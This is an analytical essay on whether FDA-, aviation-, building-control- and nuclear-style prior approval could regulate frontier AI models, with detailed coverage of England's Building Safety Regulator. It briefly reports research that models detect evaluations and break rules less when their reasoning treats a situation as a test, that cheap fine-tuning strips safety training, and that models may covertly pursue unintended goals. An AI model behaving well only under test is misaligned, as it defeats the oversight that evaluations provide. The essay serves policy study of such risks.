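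The firms are easier to identify. Drug companies are conspicuous because trials are expensive and patents require a named owner. The leading AI developers were also well known in 2024, but Carpenter and Ezell warned that cheaper training could bring in many smaller ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, soon showed how fast costs could fall. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, competed with leading American models. It uses 37 billion parameters to process each token, or fragment of a word, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a thirtieth of the $10^{26}$ that many proposals use as their threshold.

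AI falls furthest short on the condition that tests can measure risk. Drug reviewers mostly know what can go wrong. They have established measurements for liver damage, for example, and can estimate its rate from a large trial. People can list some of the harms AI might cause but can't put probabilities on them, and there are probably others that nobody has thought of. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, covers only the attacks that somebody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

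They also raised the possibility that training might teach advanced models to behave well in tests and differently afterwards. By 2025 there was evidence for parts of this. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, against 92% for people. This does not prove that models act on the difference, but Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models broke rules or hid information less often when their written reasoning treated the situation as an evaluation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large panel of experts, gives this as one reason testing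 before release has become harder.

A gate can still help, because the developers' own tests have the same weakness. If good behaviour under test halves the catch rate in the invented example from the start, a gate with the developers' test stops 1.5 dangerous models on average instead of three, and the default stops one instead of two. The gate's advantage falls from one model to half a model, while harmless models wait just as long as before.

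Regulators must also be able to see that the testing took place. A drug trial involves hospitals, patients and a plan the sponsor files in advance, whereas an AI developer can run the same test fifty times on its own computers and report the best result. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with banking, where American agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners and follow hundreds of figures about each bank every quarter. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that the government's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Government testing can be just as hard to observe, since the White House intends to keep its framework for testing models secret, according to De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

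Approval also cannot work if firms can develop products in secret. Carpenter and Ezell thought that large training runs might be hard to hide because they need huge data centres and a lot of electricity. A 2023 executive order also required companies to report large computing clusters to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A developer can also use a powerful model internally without selling it, so a rule that requires approval only before sale would not cover that use. California partly addressed this in September 2025 with SB 53, which protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to send the state government summaries of the risks from internal use.

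Finally, drug approval involves a manageable number of firms and relies on people outside the agency. Doctors and pharmacists control patients' access to drugs, insurers can refuse to pay for them, and injured patients can sue. Carpenter and Ezell found only the beginnings of such outside institutions in AI. This condition may take the longest to meet, because professions take decades to form. Some proposals from 2026 try to build these institutions. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests that industry and government may settle on something like FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

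Carpenter and Ezell see enforcement and the lack of measurable risks as the main obstacles to approving AI models, but they do not conclude that approval is impossible. They expect regulators to learn from lighter rules first, as the FDA did after 1906. They also note that European drug regulators, once more lenient, moved towards the American standard instead of undercutting it. But regulators can learn from early mistakes only if those mistakes are survivable, and Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst AI harms might not be.

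### The *Certified Safe* schematic

*Certified Safe* (2024) works out the procedure that the slogan doesn't specify. It imagines a regulator called the Federal AI Administration and follows one model from first plans to release. It bases the procedure mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, and borrows some elements from the FDA. The developer has to pass four gates.

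| Gate | Documents | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| End of planning | Compute report | Whether the model is large enough to regulate |
| Before training | Training Authorization | Whether the developer may train it, and under what security |
| End of training | Certification Basis; Project-Specific Certification Plan | What the developer must prove, and with which tests |
| Before release | Model Deployment Card; Instructions for Continued Safety | Who may use the model, how, and with what safeguards |

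In the compute report, the developer gives the number of operations it plans to use in training. Normally only models above $10^{26}$ operations continue through the approval process, which excludes most projects, but the regulator can also require a smaller model with an unusual design to go through it.

To get a Training Authorization, the developer describes the model and its data, the training timetable, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. It must also forecast what the model will be able to do at several points during training, with a margin of error. A board of outside experts and officials checks the forecasts. The forecasting requirement is clever because it gives the developer a reason to be accurate. Forecasting too high means paying for unnecessary security, while forecasting too low risks a pause halfway through an expensive training run.

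While the model trains, the regulator and the developer write the documents for the third gate. The regulator leads on the Certification Basis, a list of requirements that should together establish that the model is ready for release. The developer leads on the plan for testing each requirement. In aviation, such requirements can be exact. For instance, an aircraft's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after a landing. Unusual designs need extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32. *Certified Safe* can offer few requirements this precise for AI. One example it gives is a low score on a test for social bias.

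The developer then runs the tests and uses the results to argue that the model meets each requirement. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the developer which. If the model fails, the developer can change it or ask for permission to use it more narrowly. The Model Deployment Card lists the permitted uses, and every other use is illegal. After release, the regulator continues to evaluate the model, collects reports of incidents, inspects the company and can withdraw the certificate. The model cannot pass a gate without an explicit decision, so a slow regulator would delay it, as happens with drugs.

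*Certified Safe* lists twelve challenges and rates five of them as "deep", meaning that approval will fail without much more work on them. Two concern writing a complete list of requirements and showing that a model meets them, which is also Carpenter and Ezell's objection about tests. Another is that the threshold goes out of date. *Certified Safe* projects that the cost of training a model with the abilities that $10^{26}$ operations bought in 2024 will fall from more than $150 million to $1 million by 2028. If the regulator leaves the threshold unchanged, dangerous models will fall below it, and more and more small developers will be able to afford to cross it. Raising the threshold would reduce the workload but let more dangerous models through.

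Two of the more hopeful judgments in *Certified Safe* look weaker now. It treats secret training as a shallow problem, partly because the 2023 executive order already made large data centres report their capacity, a duty that Congress would now have to restore. It also cites the safety record of American airlines, with only two deaths since 2010, as evidence that this kind of regulation works. That figure leaves out the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people aboard a type of aircraft that the FAA had certified. *Certified Safe* discusses how Boeing kept information from the agency, and the case suggests that even a detailed process can fail when the applicant controls what the reviewers know.

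### Testing the schematic on a fine-tuned model

Suppose a developer trains a model with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations and wins approval to release it as a general assistant. The developer then fine-tunes the model on chemistry data for pharmaceutical customers, using another $10^{23}$ operations, or 0.05% of the original training. Does the chemistry version need its own approval?

The threshold does not sensibly determine when an adjusted model needs a new application. If total computing counts, every later adjustment exceeds $10^{26}$ and needs one, whereas almost none would if only the added computing counts. *Certified Safe* includes fine-tuning in the total but expects small changes to existing models to need less oversight. Under its other rules, a developer that alters the model during the review has to repeat a large share of the tests. One that fine-tunes an approved model to fix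 a safety or security problem tells the regulator and keeps the model in service while evaluators rerun some of the tests.

The chemistry version fits neither rule, because it adds an ability to a model already on sale. Whether the developer could release it would probably depend on the Model Deployment Card. If the card covers only general assistance, the developer would have to wait until the regulator widens the card. The card would be stricter than a drug label, which does not bind doctors.

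Customers who do the fine-tuning themselves are harder to regulate. *Certified Safe* recommends that the tests include fine-tuning whenever customers will be able to do it, so that the approval covers the versions they might make, but testers can try only a few of these. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that define it), anyone can alter a copy without telling the regulator. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, spent less than $200 per model to remove most of the safety training from Meta's chat models.

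Fine-tuning also undermines one of the schematic's reassurances. *Certified Safe* warns that a firm could win approval for one model and secretly deploy another, but argues that the firm would first have to train the substitute, which is hard to hide at a large scale. A fine-tuned copy of the approved model needs hardly any additional training, which would be easier to hide.

Medical device law has a better rule. Since 2022, US law has let a device maker get advance approval for a plan of future changes, including the tests it will run on each. *Safe before sale*, a 2023 report by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, included plans of this kind. Under such a plan, the developer could have listed chemistry as an area likely to change, agreed on tests for help with making poisons, and released the new version once it passed. Any change outside the plan would need a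 new application. Such a plan would not help with published weights, because the only real decision there is whether to publish them.

### The AI Now Institute's lessons

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, asked people who knew the FDA whether AI needs an FDA of its own. The participants included former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists. According to *FDA for AI* (2024), the institute's memo on the discussions, many of them concluded "No, at least not in that exact form", although the group did not try to reach a consensus. The institute's full report, *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), neither supports nor opposes a new agency.

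The report's most important claim is that approval suits applications with a definite use, such as software that reads medical scans, better than general models. Someone can test whether such an application works and whom it harms, but a general model has too many uses for anyone to list the possible harms in advance. For general models, the report recommends looking at how financial regulators treat risks to the whole financial system, and at least making developers document their models and training data.

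By contrast, *Certified Safe* proposes regulating the model but not its applications. The disagreement is partly about which harms matter. Requiring approval for applications could catch hospital software that fails some patients, but it would not stop someone from using a general model directly to plan a cyberattack.

The report also recommends that regulators ask for evidence of benefit, as the FDA does. *Certified Safe* sets requirements only for safety and security. A regulator who sees evidence of danger but none of benefit has little reason to accept any risk. But a general model has no single benefit to measure, so this lesson too is easier to put into practice for applications.

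Approval also produces knowledge. Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI developers have no comparable reason to publish what they learn about their models, and fines are a weak substitute because a rich company can budget for them.

The AI Now Institute also sees trouble in defining who is in the market, since counting every company that builds AI for its own use would include Walmart. The courts are another obstacle. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. A law on AI needs flexible wording to keep up with the technology, so the institute advises Congress to say expressly that the agency may interpret it.

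### Expertise and capture

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson made the best-known case against licensing in a 2023 essay for the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal organisation. They argue that a specialised agency is worth having when it concentrates knowledge that others lack. AI has a common technical core, but judging how much risk to accept in transport or policing takes knowledge of those fields, which existing agencies already have. They think an agency with power over every use of AI would end up regulating the whole economy. They would rather examine each use separately and strengthen existing agencies where there are gaps.

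Stein and Dunlop answer that sector regulators should handle the applications, while a central body examines the general models they are built on, for which nobody has established safety standards. This division seems better, because no transport regulator is equipped to find out whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when tested. The expertise objection is therefore strong against an agency for all AI but weak against one for a few general models.

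Such an agency may also have trouble hiring the experts it needs. According to *Certified Safe*, about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government, compared with 15% of Americans overall. It also reports that the FAA's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 people. *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay by a former White House staff member, complains that officials were holding back new models without being able to tell developers what standard to meet, and partly blames a lack of technical staff. *Certified Safe* expects few models to be under review at once, and proposes bringing in academics and using automated tests from trusted developers. Using the developers' tests would reduce the staff needed but let the regulated firms shape the standard.

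That can lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. Thierer and Chilson think the danger is greatest in agencies that regulate one industry, because established firms help write the first rules and gain from rules that raise their rivals' costs. Supporters of licensing worry about capture too. At the 2023 hearing, as Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* recounts, OpenAI's chief executive said that having only a few capable companies would make a regulator's job easier. Marcus warned that those companies might capture the regulator, and later wrote in Communications of the ACM that he was "really, really worried" about capture.

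Dunlop replies that the cost of data and computing already favours a few large firms, and that a regulator can help smaller ones, as the European Medicines Agency does through a special office. A high threshold also exempts small developers, but only until training becomes cheap enough for them to exceed it.

A captured agency that approved every model would be worse than the default. It would stop no more dangerous models than developers already do, but it would also keep competitors out and give weak tests an official seal. Publishing the criteria, the results and any dissent is probably the best protection against capture, because outsiders can then recognise a weak approval.

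In a 2026 follow-up, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, the critics put more weight on delay. They argue that officials become too cautious because mistaken refusals are harder to see than harmful approvals. They also contrast the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model often lasts. This comparison overstates the delay, since research and trials take up most of those years, but a review as long as the FDA's would still use up most of a model's commercial life. *Certified Safe* proposes saving time by planning the tests during training and reviewing results as they arrive.

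The follow-up also argues that requiring approval for a tool that generates speech looks like an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before publication. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) answers that an approval process would give developers enough procedural protection even if the First Amendment covers language models. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the censor and required a prompt decision by a court. An FDA-style process instead puts the burden on the applicant and blocks the product until the agency acts. That would be hard to defend if judges treated releasing a model like showing a film, though a process that covered only abilities such as breaking into computers would probably be easier to defend.

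### What survives the transfer

The developer's duty to produce evidence is the part of drug approval that transfers best to AI. It does not require a stable product or a trial with thousands of patients, and it moves work from the regulator to the company that knows the model. An AI regulator could also improve on the FDA by repeating the developer's tests, which may take only hours if the regulator has full access to the model and enough computing power.

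Approval for a stated use can also carry over from drugs to AI models, if it comes with a plan for changes to the model. Reviewers can't establish that a model is safe in general, because nobody can sample all its future uses. They can honestly certify only that a particular version passed particular tests under stated conditions. The approval also has to cover internal use, because developers can do harm with models they never sell.

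The incentive to keep the regulator's trust should usually carry over from drugs to AI. *Certified Safe* points out that competitors overtake the leading models every year, so a developer that loses the regulator's trust could quickly fall behind. But a developer that expected a model to put it permanently ahead would have little reason to care about its next application, and such a model may be the one that most needs review.

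*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests introducing the powers in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a safety case before starting, and eventually perhaps need permission. Notification is useful immediately because officials learn who is building what, even without reliable tests. A power to refuse permission needs such tests, because officials who cannot tell dangerous models from harmless ones will have to approve or block nearly everything.

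## Construction permits and Britain's new regulator for high-rise buildings

A building department approves a building before it exists. The owner submits drawings, officials compare them with a code, and inspectors visit the site to check that the builders are following the drawings. An agency that reviewed AI models before training would also judge a plan, but it would not have a century of experience with how such plans go wrong.

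### The ordinary building permit

In the United States, private organisations draft most building rules. The International Code Council, an association of building officials, engineers and companies, publishes the International Building Code and revises it every three years. Anyone may propose a change and argue for it at a public hearing, but public officials cast the final votes. The code has no legal force until a state or city adopts it, usually with amendments. A town of 5,000 people can therefore enforce rules on steel connections that nobody in its government could have written. European product law similarly relies on outside standards bodies.

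The regulated unit is a building on a particular site with a particular use, so an owner who turns a shop into a nightclub needs a new certificate of occupancy even if the walls don't move. The permit application contains drawings and calculations, which a licensed architect or engineer usually has to sign. A city employee, or a firm the city hires, checks them against the code and issues the permit. Work then stops for inspection at fixed points, mostly just before the next step would hide the last one, such as before builders pour concrete over reinforcing steel or close up the walls. After a final inspection the city issues the certificate of occupancy, and nobody may use the building without it.

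Large projects rarely avoid this process, because a building is hard to hide and lenders want to see the certificate, but small jobs inside a house often do. Reviewers depend on the applicant's drawings, but an inspector can visit the site to check what was built. For specialised work such as structural welds, the owner often hires the inspectors, who may therefore want to please the owner.

When officials refuse a permit, they normally list the corrections needed, and the owner resubmits. An owner who thinks the official has misread the code can go to a board of appeals. Under the model code, the board may accept an equally good alternative but may not waive a requirement. The model code requires only that officials decide within a reasonable time, so some states have added deadlines. Florida makes local governments cut the permit fee by 10% for each business day they are late, and Texas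 lets the applicant use an outside reviewer once a city is 15 days late. Both rules push slow offices to decide, but neither treats a missed deadline as approval.

Courts can overturn a building department's decisions, and insurers also check some of its work. Hurricane Andrew wrecked parts of Florida in 1992 and exposed how badly some places had enforced their building codes. The American insurance industry then began grading building departments from 1 to 10, and a poor grade can raise premiums. Few other regulators get the kind of feedback a hurricane provides, because it tests thousands of past approvals in one night.

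### Permission as of right and permission at discretion

Most building permits are available as of right, meaning officials must approve plans that meet the published rules. Zoning exceptions and many large housing projects instead need discretionary permission, which a planning board or city council may refuse even if the project breaks no rule, perhaps because the neighbours think it is too tall.

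*Does Discretion Delay Development?* (Manville, Monkkonen, Gray and colleagues, 2023) compared the two routes for apartment buildings in Los Angeles. Projects that went ahead as of right got their permits 28% faster, after allowing for differences between projects and neighbourhoods, and their timing was easier to predict. Developers partly choose their route, so some of the gap may arise because simpler projects go ahead as of right. A developer with $20 million tied up at 8% interest pays about $130,000 for each month of waiting. Developers who can't predict whether a project will be approved also have to recover the cost of the projects that fail.

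Permission as of right depends on the people who write the rules knowing beforehand which features matter. If they miss one, the official has to approve a building that complies, even if it is dangerous. Discretion lets the official act on a danger that the rules omit, but it also leaves room for favouritism and endless new demands. *What Should Be Done* objects to officials holding back AI models at their discretion, with no rules to fall back on.

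### One step or two in nuclear power

A nuclear plant takes so long to build that the regulator has to decide how much of the design it wants to see before work starts. From the 1950s, American utilities needed a construction permit, based on a preliminary design, and later an operating licence, based on the finished one. The Atomic Energy Commission granted both until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. The commission could grant a construction permit while research on some safety questions continued, if it was reasonably confident that the utility would answer them before the plant was due to be finished.

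Labour unions challenged this arrangement over the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. The majority accepted that the company was building at its own risk and that the commission could still refuse the operating licence. Justice William Douglas dissented, warning that once a company had invested millions, momentum would be on its side and not the public's. Fermi 1 got its licence, and in 1966 some of its fuel melted. The accident doesn't prove that money swayed the commission, but Douglas had identified the main danger of leaving final approval until after construction: every month of building makes it harder to refuse.

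The utility may also build a plant that it never gets to use. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island received a construction permit in 1973 and had largely finished building by the mid-1980s. By then the county government had decided that residents could not evacuate safely, and it refused to take part in emergency planning. The owner received an operating licence in 1989, after it had agreed with the state to close the plant. Shoreham never entered commercial service, and electricity customers paid for much of its roughly $6 billion cost.

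In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined licence. The company submits a nearly complete design, and one decision covers both construction and operation. The licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass, so at the end the NRC mainly has to confirm that the company built what it promised. Most of the argument therefore happens before construction, when little money is at stake.

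The combined licence also makes it harder to change the design during construction. Georgia Power and its partners received the first one in 2012, for two reactors at the Vogtle plant, and had to request amendments whenever construction departed from certain parts of the licensed design. The second reactor entered service in 2024, about seven years late, and the project cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Licensing was only one of the project's many problems, and a settled licence protects a company from a late refusal but doesn't prevent poor construction.

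Let $C$ be what a company will have spent when the regulator makes its last decision, $p$ the chance that the decision is no, and $D$ the cost of finishing the design and waiting for a full review before starting. The company prefers two steps when

$$p \cdot C < D.$$

With $6 billion at stake and a 5% chance of refusal, the expected loss is $300 million. The two-step route is then cheaper than completing the design first, if doing so would cost $400 million. If the chance of refusal is 10%, the expected loss rises to $600 million and the two-step route is more expensive. The calculation leaves out the risk to the public that the regulator will be reluctant to refuse a finished plant. It also assumes that a company can complete the design before building anything, which is often impossible for a new type of reactor. Kairos Power took the two-step route for its Hermes test reactor and received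 a construction permit in December 2023.

### What the old English system got wrong

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, spread to the outside walls, where a recent refurbishment had added combustible cladding and insulation. Seventy-two people died. The refurbishment had passed through building control, England's system for reviewing building plans and inspecting the work.

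The council's inspector told the public inquiry that budget cuts had left him "swamped", according to Inside Housing's *Austerity measures left council inspector who approved Grenfell 'reviewing 130 projects'*. He was handling 130 projects at once, some more complex than any he had worked on before. He approved the cladding and insulation without reading their specifications in full, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell building control inspector 'fell below the standards of a competent surveyor'*.

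More inspectors would have helped, but some inspectors also had a reason to be lenient. Since the 1980s, builders had been able to choose between the local council and a private inspector, so inspectors competed for business from the builders they inspected. The inquiry concluded that this created a conflict of interest, according to a summary by the law firm Beale & Co. Builders could also start work before anyone had approved their plans, so a reviewer who found a mistake might be asking for changes to a wall that was already built.

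Judith Hackitt, an engineer who reviewed the rules for the government after the fire, found widespread ignorance of the regulations, indifference to quality, confusion about who was responsible and weak enforcement. The share of projects that came before a reviewer, $s$ in the earlier inequality, was already high. England's problems were that reviewers caught only a small share $c$ of dangerous designs, and that builders could start work before getting approval.

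The new regulator should be judged against this default, which still governs shorter buildings. The Building Control Independent Panel, which Hackitt chaired, examined the wider system and reported fragmentation, conflicts of interest and uneven capacity. The *Building Control Independent Panel report government response* accepted that diagnosis in 2026.

### Three gateways

The Building Safety Act 2022 created the Building Safety Regulator. In October 2023 the regulator took over building control for the tallest buildings, so their developers can no longer choose their own inspector. The official guidance, *Building control approval for higher-risk buildings*, defines these buildings as having at least seven storeys or a height of at least 18 metres, and containing two or more homes, a hospital or a care home.

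A project passes three gateways. At gateway one, when a developer seeks planning permission, which is discretionary in England, fire safety specialists advise the local council, and the council decides how much weight to give their advice. At gateway two, the regulator must approve the detailed design before construction starts. At gateway three, it checks the finished work, and nobody may move into a new residential tower until it issues a completion certificate. Legal 500's *Higher Risk Buildings And Gateway 3* (2026) explains that hospitals and care homes also need the construction approvals but are exempt from the later rules on occupied buildings, because other law already covers them.

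*The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023* require a gateway two application to include drawings, a statement of how the design meets the building regulations, a declaration that the people involved are competent, plans for controlling construction and later changes, a plan for reporting dangerous incidents, and a fire and emergency file. The regulator must consult the fire authority. A team that normally includes a building inspector, a fire specialist and a structural engineer then assesses the application.

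The regulator must approve an application unless it is incomplete, lacks detail, shows a breach of the building regulations or has inadequate management plans. Many of those regulations describe outcomes. One requires that external walls "adequately resist" the spread of fire, having regard to the building's height, use and position. Official guidance gives examples of how to comply, but following it does not guarantee approval. A developer can therefore have a legal right to approval without knowing what the regulator will accept, which in practice gives the regulator something close to discretion.

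The regulator has 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight weeks to decide on work to an existing one, unless the applicant agrees to an extension. If it misses the deadline, the builder still may not start, but the applicant can ask a government minister, the Secretary of State, to decide instead, as *Non determination applications for higher risk buildings* sets out. Under the same regulations, the regulator's silence counts as acceptance where less is at stake. A developer has to report when work has progressed far enough to keep its approval from expiring, and the report stands unless the regulator objects within four weeks. An applicant who disagrees with a rejection can request a review and then appeal to a tribunal.

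The regulator approves the documents as submitted, and the developer has to record every change to them. If a change is major, work on the affected part of the building must stop until the regulator agrees to it. A builder who finds an urgent danger may repair it first and apply afterwards. *Certified Safe* makes a similar exception for AI developers who fix a safety problem in an approved model.

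### Three years of delays

The trade magazine Building reported that only about 10% of applications had been approved by late June 2025, though the total presumably includes the many still awaiting a decision. In July, Hackitt told a House of Lords committee that about 30,000 homes were held up at gateway two and called the implementation clunky, according to Propertymark's *Building Safety Regulator told to tackle delays* (2025).

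The table gives the median time to approval and the share of decisions that were approvals. The August 2025 figures come from Housing Today (2026), the mid-2026 ones from the Building Safety Regulator (2026), and the rest from the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026).

| Type of work | Legal limit | 2025 | April–June 2026 | 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
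| New buildings and conversions | 12 weeks | 43 weeks, 39% (August) | 22 weeks, 89% | 20 weeks, 95% |
| Cladding and other external repairs | 8 weeks | 44 weeks, 32% (November) | 35 weeks, 85% | 32 weeks, 93% |
| Internal refurbishment | 8 weeks | no separate figure | 28 weeks, 73% | 30 weeks, 91% |

Decision times for new buildings have halved, but every category of application still takes much longer than its legal limit. The published approval rates overstate how many applications succeed, because they leave out those that the regulator returned as invalid or that applicants withdrew. Between April and June 2026 the regulator decided 237 applications for internal works and closed another 299 without a decision. It approved 73% of the applications it decided, but only about 32% of all those it closed. For new buildings, including the cases closed without a decision lowers the approval rate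 from 89% to 61%. Applicants can correct an invalid form and reapply, but this adds to the delay.

The backlog has also grown, from 1,505 gateway two applications in progress in late June 2026 to 1,706 on 5 October (BCIS, *Latest building control approval application data*, 2026). Part of the increase came from developers hurrying to apply before a new building levy took effect on 1 October. They submitted 64 applications for new buildings and conversions in September and six in October. Applications had also surged in early 2024, when the transition from the old rules ended.

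### Why the regulator was slow

The Building Safety Regulator expected inspectors, fire officers and engineers from other organisations to do more than three quarters of the work on each application, while its own staff coordinated them. In written evidence to Parliament in September 2025, it admitted that the proportions had been reversed. Teams took five or six weeks of an eight-week deadline just to convene. Each application also took longer than forecast, and many more arrived for work inside existing buildings.

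The regulator also blamed applicants. It had turned away 40% of gateway two applications at the initial check, often because they lacked basic information required by law. Some of this was surely carelessness in an industry that had never had to prove compliance so fully before building. But when the regulator listed what was holding up its 91 older applications for new buildings in October 2025, the applicant was an obstacle in only 11, while 61 obstacles involved inspectors, engineers, fire specialists or the fire consultation (Building Safety Regulator, *Building control approval application data October 2025*, 2025). The regulator had already turned away the worst applications by then, so the list understates the overall effect of poor paperwork. It still suggests that better paperwork would not have cleared the queue.

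In a December 2025 report, the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee welcomed the closer scrutiny but called the delays unacceptable, after repeated complaints of decisions taking more than nine months (Tuahene, 2025, *Delays caused by Building Safety Regulator approvals leave leaseholders unsafe, say Lords*). Designing Buildings' *The Building Safety Regulator* lists the causes the committee found, including a shortage of skilled inspectors, reliance on seconded staff, poor communication, weak applications and the amount of information required before construction. The committee also wanted smaller works taken out of the process, according to The Construction Index's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords committee*. Until that happens, changes to the layout of a single flat in a tower could compete with new towers for the same inspectors.

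Some of the delay came from the failure of the old system. One private inspection company collapsed in 2024 and another failed to register under the new rules. This left the regulator with 50 partly or nearly finished towers and no access to years of construction records. The regulator let work on the towers continue at the builders' own risk while it caught up.

### The repairs of 2025 and 2026

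In August 2025 the regulator set up an Innovation Unit, with its own inspectors and engineers, to handle new buildings. The unit's first six decisions took a median of 22 working days, against a target of 65. But the earliest decisions from a new office are bound to be the quick ones, and a year later the median for all new buildings was 20 weeks. The regulator reports that repair applications submitted in 2026 are taking 22 to 26 weeks. That figure calls for the same caution, since the slowest of those applications are still undecided.

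Other changes made the gateway less rigid. The regulator now approves more designs with requirements, so builders can start while finishing less critical details. It also encourages staged applications, which let a developer get the foundations approved before submitting the rest. This brings back some of the two-step risk seen in nuclear power, because a developer who has already built the foundations has more to lose from a later refusal. Guidance on how much detail the regulator expects in repair applications appeared only in June 2026, almost three years after the gateway opened.

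By the end of June 2026, 152 of the regulator's employees and 493 outsiders had worked on building control applications. The outsiders included 222 building inspectors, 125 structural engineers and 108 fire service professionals. Only 64 of the outsiders worked in the regulator's dedicated teams. Higher pay might attract more people, but the regulator warned that this would mostly take them from the councils and fire services it depends on.

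In January 2026 the regulator moved out of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety agency, and became a separate body. The move gave it no new powers, as Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026) notes. The government eventually wants a single regulator for the whole construction industry, according to its *Progress report September 2026* (2026).

### Better than the old system?

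The strictness of the new rules has probably changed some designs early on. The fire specialists who advise on planning applications objected to 57% of them in 2022 and 17% in 2024. Developers had learned to think about fire sooner, although new guidance calling for a second staircase in tall blocks also contributed to the fall. The regulator also describes a newly completed building, inherited from the old system, where a fire engineer found multiple failures in the fire safety systems just before residents were due to move in. The regulator refused approval until the developer had fixed them. It was defending itself and had reason to choose a favourable example, but requiring approval before people move in is meant to catch this kind of failure.

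In a separate programme, the regulator checks how owners manage occupied towers. By late August 2025 it had assessed 346 applications and refused 268. It had started with the tallest buildings and those with known risk factors, so the refusal rate for all towers may be lower. Still, the old arrangements had clearly left many problems uncorrected.

Delaying a new tower leaves a site empty and some people without homes, whereas delaying the removal of dangerous cladding leaves people living behind it. The applications for new towers waiting in August 2025 covered about 37,000 homes, or 2.5% of the government's target of 1.5 million. That is serious for their builders but not enough to explain a national shortage. For repairs, the regulator approved work covering 9,956 homes in the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026. If each home waited the median 32 weeks for permission, the waits add up to about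 6,100 home-years. The old rules would have let the work start at once, though perhaps without anyone competent to judge whether the new wall was safer than the old one.

So for repairs, requiring approval before work starts has to catch a lot of bad work to justify the delays, and a quick review of the main risks followed by close inspection might do better. The case for prior approval is stronger for new towers, because a mistake may stay in the building for decades. Nobody can yet measure how many mistakes the regulator is catching. The rise in approvals from 39% to 95% could reflect better applications or more lenient reviewers, and by November 2026 no new building approved at gateway two had reached its final assessment at gateway three.

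### Reviewing AI before release

Building control regulates work in progress, whereas many proposals for AI focus on release to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines internal deployment before release. At this stage only the developer uses the system, for example to automate its own research.

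They examined how other industries handle dangerous products before release, including experimental aircraft, reactor research, drugs and medical devices. They gave most weight to pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, which they considered most similar to AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly harm can spread. Three practices recurred in these industries: assessing and reducing risks under some oversight, sharing safety information with selected outsiders, and limiting who may use the product internally.

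American law has examples of each. A company must generally notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical commercially, although small amounts for research are exempt. Testing an unregistered pesticide on more than ten acres usually requires a permit. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, and their staff must pass a security screening before handling them. These rules depend on quantity, acreage or access, which an inspector can check without predicting exactly what the product will do.

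Stix and colleagues recommend that AI companies test a model for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, before using it internally. They also recommend that companies set rules on who may use the model, share information about it with government agencies, and create an internal board to oversee the decision. They address these recommendations to the companies themselves, so the board that could stop a model would belong to the firm that wants to use it, whereas English builders who chose their own inspectors at least had to hire someone from outside.

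## How export licensing works

The purpose of export licensing is to limit who may use a dangerous product, one of the practices that Stix and colleagues found across industries. Officials judge a sale by who will receive the product, where it will go and what the buyer will do with it. Licensing therefore regulates individual transactions. A company may be free to sell a machine tool to a factory in Canada but need permission to sell the same tool to a weapons laboratory in China.

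### When a company needs a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for the American system. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (the Bureau) applies the law through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover most commercial goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items that have both civilian and military uses. The State Department licenses most weapons exports under a separate law.

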